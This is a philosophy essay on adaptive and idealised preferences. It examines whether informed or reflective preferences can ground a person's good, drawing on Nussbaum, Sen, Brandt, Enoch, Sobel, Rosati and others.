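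Nussbaum objects that Elster condemns too many preferences. Children who want to fly like birds soon drop the wish, and are probably better off without it. Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people give up such ambitions when they see what they can achieve, without a deliberate plan to shape their characters. These changes resemble the fox's, but excluding the resulting preferences would be strange. Unconscious adaptation is therefore not enough to make a preference bad, and a screen has to distinguish harmless adjustments from harmful ones.

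### Contentment among deprived people

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, describes how people who have long been deprived may adjust in ways that hide serious harm. They may be resigned to their fate, or may accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in "small mercies" and want only what seems feasible, since this spares them disappointment. If we measure their welfare by their happiness or their satisfied desires, they may not seem badly off. Sen thinks they are, because hunger and illness are bad for a person whatever she says about her welfare. Some writers claim that a typical woman in rural India would not understand a question about her own welfare, or would answer by describing her family's. Sen replies that where women do think this way, their attitude helps to sustain unequal shares of food and medical care.

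Nussbaum gives several examples from India. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women simply had to put up with it. She later left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and supported the children while her husband spent his earnings on himself. She did not protest, because she regarded all this as the way things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about their condition and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and would not have chosen to return to their old way of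 life.

Information probably explains much of the change in Andhra Pradesh, where the women had not known that their conditions were unhealthy. It might have changed Jayamma's attitude less, because she knew how her employer and husband treated her but did not think they were wronging her. An idealiser can count the wrong as further information only if it already existed for Jayamma to discover.

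### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt hoped to remove mistaken desires without judging what is worth wanting. He recognised in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that some mistakes are too deep-seated to be corrected by telling someone the facts. In his cognitive psychotherapy, a person therefore brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. Nobody may influence her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced moods. Her desire is rational if it would survive or result from this process, and irrational if it would not survive. Suppose a man has avoided all dogs since one bit him when he was four. His aversion might gradually fade if, each time he saw a dog, he pictured the many friendly ones he has met, in which case it would count as irrational.

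Brandt expected the process to remove four kinds of desire:

- desires that depend on false beliefs;
- desires that generalise from untypical examples, like the man's aversion to dogs;
- desires that people take from their culture and could not have got from experience, such as an aversion to collecting rubbish or to marrying someone of another race or religion;
- desires that early deprivation has exaggerated.

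Brandt's example of early deprivation comes from a letter to a newspaper advice column. The writer's husband had grown up fatherless during the Depression and was now wealthy, but he still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thought such a craving would diminish once the person became aware of its causes.

The process could also remove desires that have nothing wrong with them. In an example of Allan Gibbard's, someone who dwelt vividly on what happens to food inside his companions' bodies might be too disgusted to enjoy dining with them. His earlier pleasure did not depend on any mistake about digestion, but Brandt's definition implies that his wish to dine in company was irrational. Brandt cannot dismiss digestion as irrelevant to the pleasures of dinner, because he counts a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. David Velleman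 raised the further problem that people can picture the same facts vividly in different ways.

Nussbaum doubts that the procedure is value-free. By excluding the influence of prestige and punishment, Brandt already shows a high regard for independence. Nussbaum agrees that a child without any cultural training would probably feel no disdain for rubbish collectors, but such a child might also lack an aversion to cruelty and a passion for justice. If the procedure removed every attitude that people can learn only from a culture, it would remove too much. Calling the rich man's thrift exaggerated also requires some idea of how much people should care about money.

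### Christman and Mele on how people acquire their desires

A desire with a bad history can pass Brandt's test if it is entrenched enough. John Christman therefore looks at the history itself. In 1991 he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire, meaning roughly that it is truly her own, only if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

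If the musician had noticed at fifteen how her parents' friends and records were shaping her, she would probably have been pleased, so her love of music passes the test. Betty, who took up a cause to impress her friend Beatrice, would have been ashamed to notice this, so her zeal fails. Clara's zeal had the same source, but she would have laughed and carried on, so hers passes.

The test is less useful when someone's upbringing has also shaped her opinion of that upbringing. A girl whose parents teach her that good daughters defer to men may notice what they are doing and approve, because she already believes them. Christman can answer that this kind of education inhibits self-reflection. But every education encourages some questions and discourages others, so he still has to say which influences inhibit reflection and which make it possible.

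Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann works extraordinarily hard and loves it, and developed her values herself over many years. Beth is just as gifted but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth is now as devoted to philosophy as Ann, and when she reflects on her life she wholeheartedly approves of it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. If he is right, we cannot tell whether someone's devotion is autonomous from her present psychology alone.

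The dean wronged Beth, and she would have every reason to be furious if she found out. But philosophy may be just as valuable for her as for Ann, since she might get as much from a good day's work. Similarly, Dorsey thinks Faith's pill would leave her as well off as becoming an astronaut would.

Mele's idea of bypassing is also hard to apply to childhood. A two-year-old can hardly assess values, so her parents bypass no mature capacity when they teach her what to admire. But what they teach her will influence how she later assesses other values. A screen based on bypassing would exclude the values that the brainwashers instilled in Beth in one night, yet it might allow a habit of deference that a girl's parents instilled before she could question it.

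### A contented nun and a disabled woman

Suppose a girl from a poor family has to choose between a convent and a marriage she dreads. She enters the convent reluctantly, but after thirty years she would not trade her life for any other. Her love of the convent probably began as an adjustment to limited options. Brandt would have her vividly imagine marriage, children and travel. Her contentment might survive, or the exercise might just make her restless, as thinking about digestion can spoil a dinner.

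The result of Christman's test depends on when we imagine her attending to the process. At seventeen she might have resisted anything that would reconcile her to the convent, but at forty-seven she is grateful for the process that did. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that an adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform people. This describes the nun well, but anyone who uses her preferences as a standard still has to choose between the two points.

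Consider a woman who lost the use of her legs in an accident at twenty. She gave up mountaineering, took up chess and politics, and values her life as it is. She knows far better than other people do what her life is like, but some would discount her opinion because her preferences have clearly adapted to her options. They think anyone in her position would learn to be satisfied. But their own attachment to walking has also adapted to the bodies they have, so if adaptation were enough to discredit her preference, it would discredit theirs too. They seem to discount her contentment because they have already decided that her condition is bad.

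Like Jayamma, the disabled woman faced limits she could not remove and stopped longing for what lay beyond them. Most people would accept her judgement of her own life, but would not think that Jayamma's acquiescence made her wages fair. The difference seems to lie in the injustice at the kiln, not in how the two women adjusted.

### Whether adaptation is the problem

Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. People's preferences are generally sensitive to their past choices, and an ordinary preference gives someone at least some reason to act on it. If a man who failed to become a surgeon now loves teaching, he has a reason to teach, and he would gain nothing by pining for surgery. Bruckner therefore starts with a presumption in favour of adaptive preferences, and uses the person's own appraisal of them to decide which are worth pursuing. Ben Colburn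 had claimed that preferences formed through covert influences are defective, but Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn's argument does not establish this. Nussbaum's examples support Bruckner, since children rarely notice when they stop wanting to fly.

The nun and the disabled woman would both approve of their preferences on reflection. Jayamma might approve of hers too, if she reflected and concluded again that this was how things had to be. Bruckner acknowledges that some reflection is inadequate, because people can reflect on circular preferences and still endorse them. But he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would demand too much. He needs a level of reflection that would undermine Jayamma's preferences without undermining nearly everyone else's, and it is hard to say what that level would be.

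In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dorsey argues that adaptation does not explain why some adaptive preferences are troubling. We can test his claim by keeping a preference the same and changing its history. Suppose a woman has every opportunity but comes to like a life of hunger and beatings. Her preference is at least as alarming as Vasanti's acquiescence, although she has not adapted to anything. Not everyone accepts Dorsey's conclusion, but even *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), a reply to him, acknowledges that philosophers have offered many competing explanations of the problem without reaching a consensus.

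Serene Khader makes harm part of her definition of an adaptive preference in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, as quoted in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Such a preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one we think the person might give up if she examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, partly because it locates the problem in them instead of in their deprivation. She also fears that it would lead development workers to encourage women to abandon their existing values. The reviewer objects, with some justice, that a policy can be disrespectful even if the diagnosis behind it is true.

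Khader also warns outsiders against finding adaptive preferences where there are none. A woman may risk catching HIV from her husband because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refuses unprotected sex. She has chosen what seems the least bad of her options and does not prefer the danger itself. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation, as someone who pitied the nun might. These warnings are sensible, but following them requires some idea of what flourishing is. Khader keeps hers vague and wants development workers to refine it in discussion with the women concerned. Even so, a woman's preference can fail to meet that standard, however firmly she holds it.

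### The dilemma for screens

Every screen needs a standard for deciding which preferences to exclude. If the standard comes from the person's own preferences, it has the same kind of history as the preferences it tests. If it comes from elsewhere, something other than preference helps determine what is valuable.

Christman and Bruckner rely mainly on what a person would resist or endorse. But a girl whose parents taught her to defer may well endorse deference, and Betty's dislike of vanity also came from her childhood. Khader and Nussbaum appeal openly to ideas of what a good human life requires. They can do so consistently because they do not claim that preferences constitute value, but an idealiser who does claim this cannot use their answer.

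Some theorists try to avoid the choice by building the standard into the procedure. The economist John Harsanyi held that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is her own "true" preferences, those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum observes that Vasanti, terrified about how she would survive without her husband, hardly seems to have been in such a state. But if a suitable state of mind requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, the procedure already contains those values.

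Nussbaum makes a similar point about SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in Ahmedabad. Its members make videos of poor women doing unfamiliar work, which give viewers the confidence to try it themselves. The videos seem to improve the viewers' preferences because we think self-respect is good. Other videos could teach women to stay at home all day, but we would not say those videos revealed what the women truly wanted.

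Mele's screen still faces the dilemma, even though whether the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities is a matter of fact. Whether a preference began on a Tuesday is also a matter of fact, so someone has to explain why bypassing disqualifies a preference and starting on a Tuesday does not. If the explanation is that Beth objects to bypassing, then the screen depends on her preferences, and the brainwashers could have removed that objection too. If bypassing disqualifies her new values whatever she thinks about it, then self-government matters independently of her preferences.

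An idealiser can reply that a standard may be a person's own and still be fallible. A woman who does not want to be ruled by fear can use that wish to criticise her acceptance of low pay. If the wish later makes her reckless, she can correct it using her concern for her children. She never needs a standard with a spotless history. Vasanti may have done something like this, since she already thought the abuse was bad before she came to see it as a violation of her rights. Khader holds that deprived people fail to want some things that are good for them but still want others, which suggests that many of them have similar attitudes to build on.

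This reply shows that people can criticise their own preferences without an outside standard, and most people may need no other screening. It helps less when someone's standards have all adapted together. If Jayamma's pride in endurance, her view of marriage and her sense of fairness all favoured acceptance, she could test each against the others and find no reason to change any of them.

The reply also leaves it unclear why Vasanti's change of mind was a correction. A confident campaigner against domestic violence could come to believe, after years of intimidation by her husband, that a wife should put up with abuse. She could use her lifelong respect for tradition to criticise her former pride, and by the standards she ended up with, she would have corrected a mistake. An idealiser will want to disqualify her new preference because intimidation produced it. But she would no longer object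 to the intimidation, so the idealiser needs a reason that does not come from her own views.

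## Why idealise preferences at all

An idealiser needs a reason for every change she makes to what people actually want, such as disqualifying a preference because intimidation produced it. Most people would agree that a well-informed preference is a better guide than an ignorant one. But Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that idealisers cannot accept the obvious explanation of this.

### The watch and the time

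It makes sense to keep your watch's battery charged and its mechanism clean, because there is a right time whatever the watch shows, and a watch in good condition is more likely to show it. Now suppose the reading on your watch determined what time it was. Whatever it showed would be correct, and you would no longer have this reason to maintain the watch.

Enoch's "natural answer" to the question of why we idealise is that better conditions make us more likely to get something right. A realist about value can give this answer, since she thinks a well-informed person is better at detecting what is worth wanting. Someone who thinks that preferences constitute value cannot give it, because on her view there is no separate value for preferences to detect. Improving preferences before consulting them then seems like repairing a watch that determines the time and so could never be wrong.

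Other philosophers, including Arthur Ripstein and Elijah Millgram, have made similar complaints, but Enoch's conclusion is the strongest. He thinks idealisers have no good reason to choose one idealisation over another, or to move away from actual preferences at all. They seem to have begun with the simple theory, noticed that it recommends drinking petrol, and added ideal conditions to avoid that result.

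### The other answers Enoch considers

An idealiser might reply that avoiding embarrassing results is a good reason to change a theory. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised preferences always give the right results, but answers that many theories could do the same, so a theory needs something else to recommend it. For example, a complete list of what is good for each person would also give the right results, but it would not explain them.

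Enoch admits that better results would be reason enough to idealise if idealisers' original motives had been neutral between actual and idealised preferences, but he argues that those motives favoured actual preferences. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be capable of explaining what she does, and it is actual motives that explain behaviour. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her as she actually is, not her idealised advisor. Enoch thinks both would have been content with actual preferences if the results had been tolerable.

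Sobel's arguments are stronger than Enoch's here. Williams wanted to allow that people can have reasons that fail to move them, which would be impossible if reasons had to move people as they actually are. As for Railton's worry about alienation, a visitor who asks local people where to eat does not regard the preferences she forms on their advice as alien to her. Enoch's alternative would also give authority to all of a person's actual desires, including those she disowns, which can hardly be the best way to keep her good from alienating her.

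Lewis had suggested a different reason for idealising, based on how people already deliberate. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and then trust our judgement more. Enoch agrees that we do this, but thinks it is because we believe, perhaps without realising it, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps us find them. If so, the practice supports the view that preferences track value, even if the belief behind it is false.

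An idealiser can accept all this and propose a reform. She can say that there are no independent values, and that we should keep imagining options carefully but give up the belief that led us to do so. Enoch concedes that his argument does not refute this proposal. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as reforms of roughly this kind.

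The reform helps less against the bootstrapping objection. Suppose a village has always consulted an oracle before planting because people thought she could see the future. If they stopped believing this, they could still consult her, perhaps because it prevents quarrels about when to plant. But they would have lost their old reason for following her advice and would need to decide whether the new one was good enough. Similarly, an idealiser who gives up independent value has to say what reason remains for deferring to informed preferences.

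### Sobel's reply: wanting the option as it is

Sobel's reason for idealising preferences is that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. Sobel accepts that, in an ordinary sense, she wants to marry him. But she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and if she got her wish she might well say that it was not what she really wanted. If something is good for a person because she wants it, it makes sense to ask whether she wants it as it actually is. Sidgwick had already required that a person have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the thing she wants would be like.

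Ripstein argued that we cannot choose between idealisations without looking at the results they give. Sobel answers with the example of a test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They could do this double-blind and without any view about which flavour ought to win. The precautions are reasonable because they let her taste each flavour properly.

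Sobel therefore agrees with Enoch that idealising helps us track something that is already there, but he thinks we track what an option would be like, not how valuable it is. The woman can be wrong about what the marriage would be like, even if her preference could not be wrong once she knew. This seems a good answer to the comparison with the watch. Sobel also doubts that idealisers rigged their theories to get the results they wanted. It is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a strange choice for that purpose.

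His reason also explains why some information should not count. If learning about snails caused people to want to count blades of grass, they would have no better idea than before of what counting grass is like. Similarly, a diner who dwells on his companions' digestion gets no better idea of what the dinner will be like. Sobel notes that Lewis required only accurate imagination and Williams only the absence of false beliefs, presumably because a person does not need every truth to understand what an option would be like.

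Even a forecast limited in this way may be impossible. In earlier work, Sobel asked how someone could compare all her possible first kisses. After sampling several, she could no longer experience another as a first kiss.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained his challenge to theorists who let some of our responses determine value and exclude others. A critic can also press Sobel about desires a person does not yet have. If Sobel is indifferent to pineapple but would love it if he tried it, he has no desire that more information could make more accurate. His argument explains why an existing desire should be accurate before it counts, but it explains less clearly why a merely possible desire should count at all.

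Donald Hubin avoids this problem by relying only on what people actually want for its own sake. On his view, pineapple could be good for Sobel because he already wants to taste delicious things, and someone's disappointment at getting what she asked for is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. This makes idealisation largely unnecessary, but Enoch asks Hubin, as he asks other theorists, why these desires count and others do not. Hubin can reply that a desire for a means depends on a further desire, so nothing is lost by leaving it out.

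### Colours in daylight

A ripe tomato looks red in daylight and dull brown under an orange street lamp, but we don't think it changes colour at dusk. Some philosophers hold that being red just is being disposed to look red to normal observers in normal light. If they are right, our responses constitute colour, yet we ignore many of them. Defenders of idealisation have used this comparison to argue that Enoch's natural answer cannot be the only one.

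That seems right. We have good practical reasons to prefer daylight for judging colour, since people in daylight can distinguish more surfaces and usually agree about them. These reasons don't require redness to be independent of how things look.

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, gives a similar defence of idealised attitudes, which he finds in Hume and Adam Smith. Acting on immediate reactions causes practical problems. For example, if I praise my friends for what I condemn in strangers, and you do the same with yours, we will struggle to agree about how to treat anyone. To solve such problems, we learn to discount some reactions and rely on others, and so we come to treat certain points of view as authoritative, without assuming that they reveal independent truths. Different problems lead us to different points of view. Kauppinen imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, who dresses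 brilliantly and is mean to her assistants. An ideal critic would endorse admiring her but an impartial spectator would not, so she is aesthetically but not morally admirable.

Kauppinen also uses ideal subjects to explain why some reasons for admiring people are of the wrong kind. If my sincere admiration of Kim Jong-un would save a hundred dissidents, I might have an excellent reason to admire him, but he would not be any more admirable. Brunero's *Idealization and the Wrong Kind of Reasons* gives counterexamples to this part of the proposal. They do not obviously affect the practical reason for idealising, which could be sound even if ideal subjects cannot explain why some reasons are of the wrong kind.

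However, a practical reason for choosing a standard gives that standard only limited authority. If people had always lived under orange lamps, they might have used those as their standard for colour, and they would not have been mistaken. This is easy to accept about colour, because calling a tomato red does not tell anyone how to live, but it is harder to accept about value. A community of Darwin's intelligent bees might solve its practical problems very well by treating it as a duty to kill their brothers.

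Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, criticises the analogy with colour itself, arguing against Michael Smith. He thinks a responsible person does not respond to what seems morally desirable the way she sees a colour, because she appraises it in the light of many moral considerations. You can see that a tomato is red without weighing anything up, but a man deciding whether to give away his inheritance has to think about his children, his promises and the people he could help. If these considerations already count for or against the gift, his response depends on reasons that were there before it. An idealiser can reply that they count only because he cares about them, but she then has to explain their force in terms of his concerns, which the comparison with colour does not do.

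### Four kinds of correction

In *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism*, Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. He thinks the basic idea of subjectivism requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Peter Königs doubts that there is a basic idea to appeal to. Subjectivists often say that what is good for a person must "fit" her or "resonate" with her, and he argues in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) that no statement of this idea supports their view. Dorsey's point about roles matters even if Königs is right, because a reason for one kind of correction may not be a reason for another.

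Consider Marta, who is thinking of leaving her job to buy a small vineyard. An idealisation could correct her preferences in four ways.

| What it corrects | Marta's actual attitude | Her corrected attitude |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake about means | She plans to plant a grape that will not ripen so far north | She plans to plant one that will |
| A mistake about what the option is | She pictures long evenings among the vines | She knows about the frost, the debts and the dirty tanks, and wants the vineyard a little less |
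| A conflict | She also wants to live near her brother, who is ill and lives 300 miles away | She puts one of the two first |
| An ultimate aim | She cares most about a quiet life | After years of reflection, she cares most about politics |

Sobel's reason easily applies to the grapes, since Marta wants to make wine and cannot do it with fruit that never ripens. It also applies to her picture of the vineyard, and not only as advice about means, because a season's work might change what she wants for its own sake. She might discover, for instance, that she loves pruning, which she had never thought about. Her new desire would still be a response to what the work is like.

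The conflict with her brother's needs is more difficult. Accurate information would resolve it if Marta spent a month with him and found that she no longer cared much about wine. But suppose she sees both futures clearly and still wants both. She might want the vineyard more strongly and yet wish that she cared more about her brother. Lewis would look to what she desires to desire. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that theories in Hume's tradition give no reason to prefer such a second-order desire to a stronger ordinary one. Settling this either way would not improve Marta's understanding of the vineyard or her brother's illness. She may also want to stop feeling torn, which gives her a reason to settle the matter but no reason to favour either option.

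Sobel's reason gives even less support to the change in Marta's ultimate aim, assuming that she learns nothing new about quiet lives or political ones. She already knew what a quiet life was like and wanted one, so her later desire is no more accurate than her earlier one. This is a problem for broader accounts but not for Sobel, who defends giving people information, not everything that might happen to them during long reflection. Carlsmith explains in *On the limits of idealized values* that part of the view's appeal is the Humean thought that you can learn from the world how to achieve your ends but not which ends to pursue, so your ends must in some sense already be in you. He also wants the view to allow that people can make mistakes about what they should value. It is hard to satisfy both wishes in Marta's case, because if her ends were already in her, it is unclear why replacing them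 should count as correcting a mistake.

Marta might already want to live by whatever she would care about after years of reflection. Many thoughtful people do, and this wish would give her a reason of her own to defer to her later self. But her neighbour may have no such wish, and Sobel's argument would not show that the neighbour was missing anything. Alternatively, reflection might have shown Marta that political life is worth more than a quiet one, but then, as with Faith's two careers, her new aim would reflect a value political life already had.

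It is often hard to tell whether someone has learned what an option is like or has changed their ultimate aims. A man who visits a prison may come to care much more about justice, partly because he now knows what a cell is like and partly because the visit has changed his aims. An idealiser who relies on Sobel's reason has to separate these effects, which the man himself may be unable to do.

### What accuracy adds

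The Inheritance premise is that idealised preferences have no better claim to guide us than the preferences we started with. Sobel's argument shows that this is too strong. If a man wants to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains petrol, what he would want if he knew has a better claim to guide him than what he wants now. That better claim need not come from any independent value, because it can come from his existing desire for something nice to drink.

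The critic can give this up without losing much. Suppose that a preference's claim has two parts: h, whatever claim it has merely because someone holds it, and a, the claim it gains by being accurate. Idealisation raises a to its maximum, A, and leaves h as it was. Let P again be the musician's preferences and Q those she would have had on the farm. According to the No-privilege premise, h(P) ≤ h(Q). It follows that

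c(I(P)) = h(P) + A ≤ h(Q) + A = c(I(Q)).

The original proof, which compared I(P) with Q, no longer works, but the critic can still compare I(P) with I(Q). She then needs only a weaker form of Inheritance, the claim that idealisation removes mistakes from a preference but gives it no advantage over a rival that is equally free of mistakes.

To reject this weaker premise, an idealiser would have to find something in idealisation that favours the musician over the farmer. Sobel mentions a second defence, in the spirit of Hume, which holds that desires cannot be true or false, so the most reason can do for them is supply all the facts. On this view, a desire formed with all the facts is not arbitrary. Sobel sets this defence aside because most idealisers have not had it in mind, and Hallvard Lillehammer objects that it relies on an unexplained standard of rationality. Even if the defence succeeds,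 it applies equally to both women. Neither woman's desire would be arbitrary in the sense of resting on a mistake, but each could still easily have been otherwise.

The idealiser also cannot appeal to the greater worth of music, because the musician's preferences would then be tracking a value that does not depend on them. Appealing to the musician's own deepest concerns does not help either, since the farmer has deepest concerns too. This is a narrower form of Enoch's challenge. He was wrong that idealisers have no reason to correct preferences, but Sobel's reason for correcting them gives no grounds for ranking one well-informed person's ends above another's.

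Whether a defender needs more than accuracy depends on what she is trying to explain. Accuracy is surely enough for preferences about ice cream flavours. It may also be enough for much of Marta's decision, since she wants to know what running a vineyard would be like and how much she would miss her brother. It would not help her to hear that with other parents she would have wanted to be a dentist. Preferences about how to treat other people are different. A landlord and his tenant might both know exactly what an eviction would be like for the tenant's family and still want opposite things, and the tenant could reasonably ask why the accuracy of the landlord's preference should matter to him.

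## Whether idealised values are discovered or made

Marta cares most about a quiet life, but we supposed that after years of reflection she would care most about politics. This can be true only if there is one thing she would come to care about most. An analogous question is how fast she would run a mile if she were fitter. It has no answer until someone specifies a training plan, since a year of sprinting and a year of hill-walking would have different results. Even with a particular plan, her time might vary with the weather and how well she slept. And if the answer were six minutes, she would still need a reason to care about running a mile in that time.

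Similarly, Marta can discover what she would value after idealisation only if a specified procedure gives a single result. She also needs a reason to defer to that result if it is to guide her. The proof of the bootstrapping objection assumed a single result, because it used I(P) for *the* outcome of idealising the musician's preferences. If different ways of reflecting could lead to different outcomes, an idealiser would have to choose one before comparing it with what the farmer wants.

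### Many ways of knowing the facts

Richard Brandt tried to specify an exact procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) summarises it, a person relies on the accepted science of his day, publicly available evidence and logic. A fact counts only if its content would affect particular desires of his, not if it would merely make him gloomy about everything.

Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that different representations may affect a person's desires differently. Carlsmith describes Denny, who is inclined to buy a grand piano although he knows that a malaria charity could use the $10,000 to save several lives. If Denny imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. But he could imagine them by studying a chart, by watching a film about one sick child, or by picturing his own daughter with a fever. He could also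 imagine, just as vividly, playing Schubert every evening for thirty years. All of these representations could be accurate, so telling him to be accurate and vivid isn't enough to determine what he would want.

It is even harder to say what a person would want if he knew everything. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) quotes a further argument of Velleman's, that nobody can know everything, so a person could do so only if his mind were very different. Many different changes to his mind would be enough, and they might leave him with different desires. Unless we specify which change we mean, there may be no answer to what is good for him, and we need a better reason for choosing one than that we like the result.

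### One judge for incompatible lives

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one. Whichever a woman chooses, she will become a different person and come to value some of what that life contains. On a full-information account, which life is better for her depends on which she would want if she knew what both were like.

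Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. A description is not enough, because someone who has never prayed can't learn from a report what it is like to have prayed daily for thirty years. If she somehow lived both lives, but remembered the secular one while living the religious one, she would not experience the religious life as a woman who had known nothing else would. Comparing first kisses raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In Campbell's example, someone lives through 1963 in many possible lives. If she remembers them all, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will have its full effect on her only once.

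She might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. She would then experience each life properly, but it is unclear who should compare them. Campbell asks whether we should idealise Susan as she was at five, as she was at twenty, or as she is now, at fifty. If people judge best at the end of their lives, we have to consult all the old women Susan might become, and they may disagree. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel also thinks that our limitations fundamentally shape how we value things, so a judge without them might value things very differently from us.

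Campbell defends a narrower kind of comparison. His judge lives each life as often as she likes, without remembering the others while living it, and then compares the lives in pairs. A life gets two points if it wins a comparison, one if she cannot decide, and none if it loses. Suppose she cannot decide between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. Then X scores 1 + 2 = 3, Y scores 1 + 1 = 2, and Z scores 1 + 0 = 1, so she can still rank them. Loeb worried that repetition would make a judge bored or bitter, but this judge experiences each life as if for the first time. Campbell concedes that she cannot fully appreciate two incompatible lives at once, but people cannot fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once either, and they still know which they prefer.

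However, this judge only rates how satisfying each life feels from the inside. Campbell expects different judges to agree because they only have to detect the satisfaction already there in each life. He doesn't expect them to agree about which life they *want*. A judge might find that the most satisfying life open to her was that of a serial killer, and still not want to live it. He admits that if there were no fact about how satisfying a life was, he would know of no adequate solution to the problem of too many voices. Someone who thinks that preferences constitute value is in that position, because on her view there is no fact about which life is better until the judges have stated their preferences.

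We could also do without a judge. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on whether you prefer it to another life. This sensibly avoids the need for someone who can appreciate everything, but it gives up the idea that an informed preference can settle which of two lives is better. It also favours neither life if the musician would have loved farming just as much.

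### Whether the advisor still speaks for you

Even if one advisor could appreciate every life, Rosati doubts that the actual person would have to care what that advisor wanted. Suppose a woman upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand what this is like for them, but the woman may have none, and so may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of herself wants. Norlin (1995) compares her to someone who hates chocolate and is told that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order chocolate pie.

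Rosati also argues that such an advisor may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, the advisor must be able to appreciate both. Anyone who could do that would be so changeable that she might have no character of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this shows only that the advisor is hard to imagine. He adds that the argument applies only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that required her to know everything she is *capable* of knowing might avoid it. The advisor would then remain recognisably human, but we would still have to define what someone is capable of knowing, since she could know more if she learned another language or studied for ten more years.

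Another reply concerns ideals. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may hope to become someone with different ones. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her current motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder advisor. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to a tactless woman who is happy as she is.

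Murphy compares these worries with objections to Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Critics have argued that such people are too detached from any particular context to make decisions, and that their decisions would not bind real people.

Carlsmith illustrates how far an idealised advisor could be from the person it advises. No human brain could hold full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. It tells him that the machines are computing something for which he has no concept. It says that this thing is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith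 knows that he would agree if he became this being, but he cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes a limit on such advisors. He argues that what my informed self can reasonably want me to want is limited by what it can reliably convey to me, so its advice cannot rest on changes in its desires that it cannot publicly justify. The galactic advisor could not, for this reason, insist on its machines. But this restriction may exclude good advice along with bad, since a five-year-old cannot see the point of much that she will value at forty.

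Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. We could perhaps enlarge an ant's mind until it knew everything, but it would be strange to treat what the resulting creature wanted as the truth about what the ant should want. If humans are different, something must explain why. One difference is that humans can care what a wiser version of themselves would think, but then the wiser version gets its authority from their caring.

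### A retreat and a community

Suppose a woman called Nadia gives solitude a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means that she cares only about company and 1 that she cares only about being alone. She starts at 0.5. A long retreat would move her halfway to 1, and a period in a close community would move her halfway to 0. If her present weight is *w*, then

after a retreat: *w* becomes (*w* + 1)/2

after living in a community: *w* becomes *w*/2.

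If she goes on the retreat first, the weight she gives solitude rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If she joins the community first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. Either way she knows both from experience, but she ends up caring more about company in the first case and more about solitude in the second.

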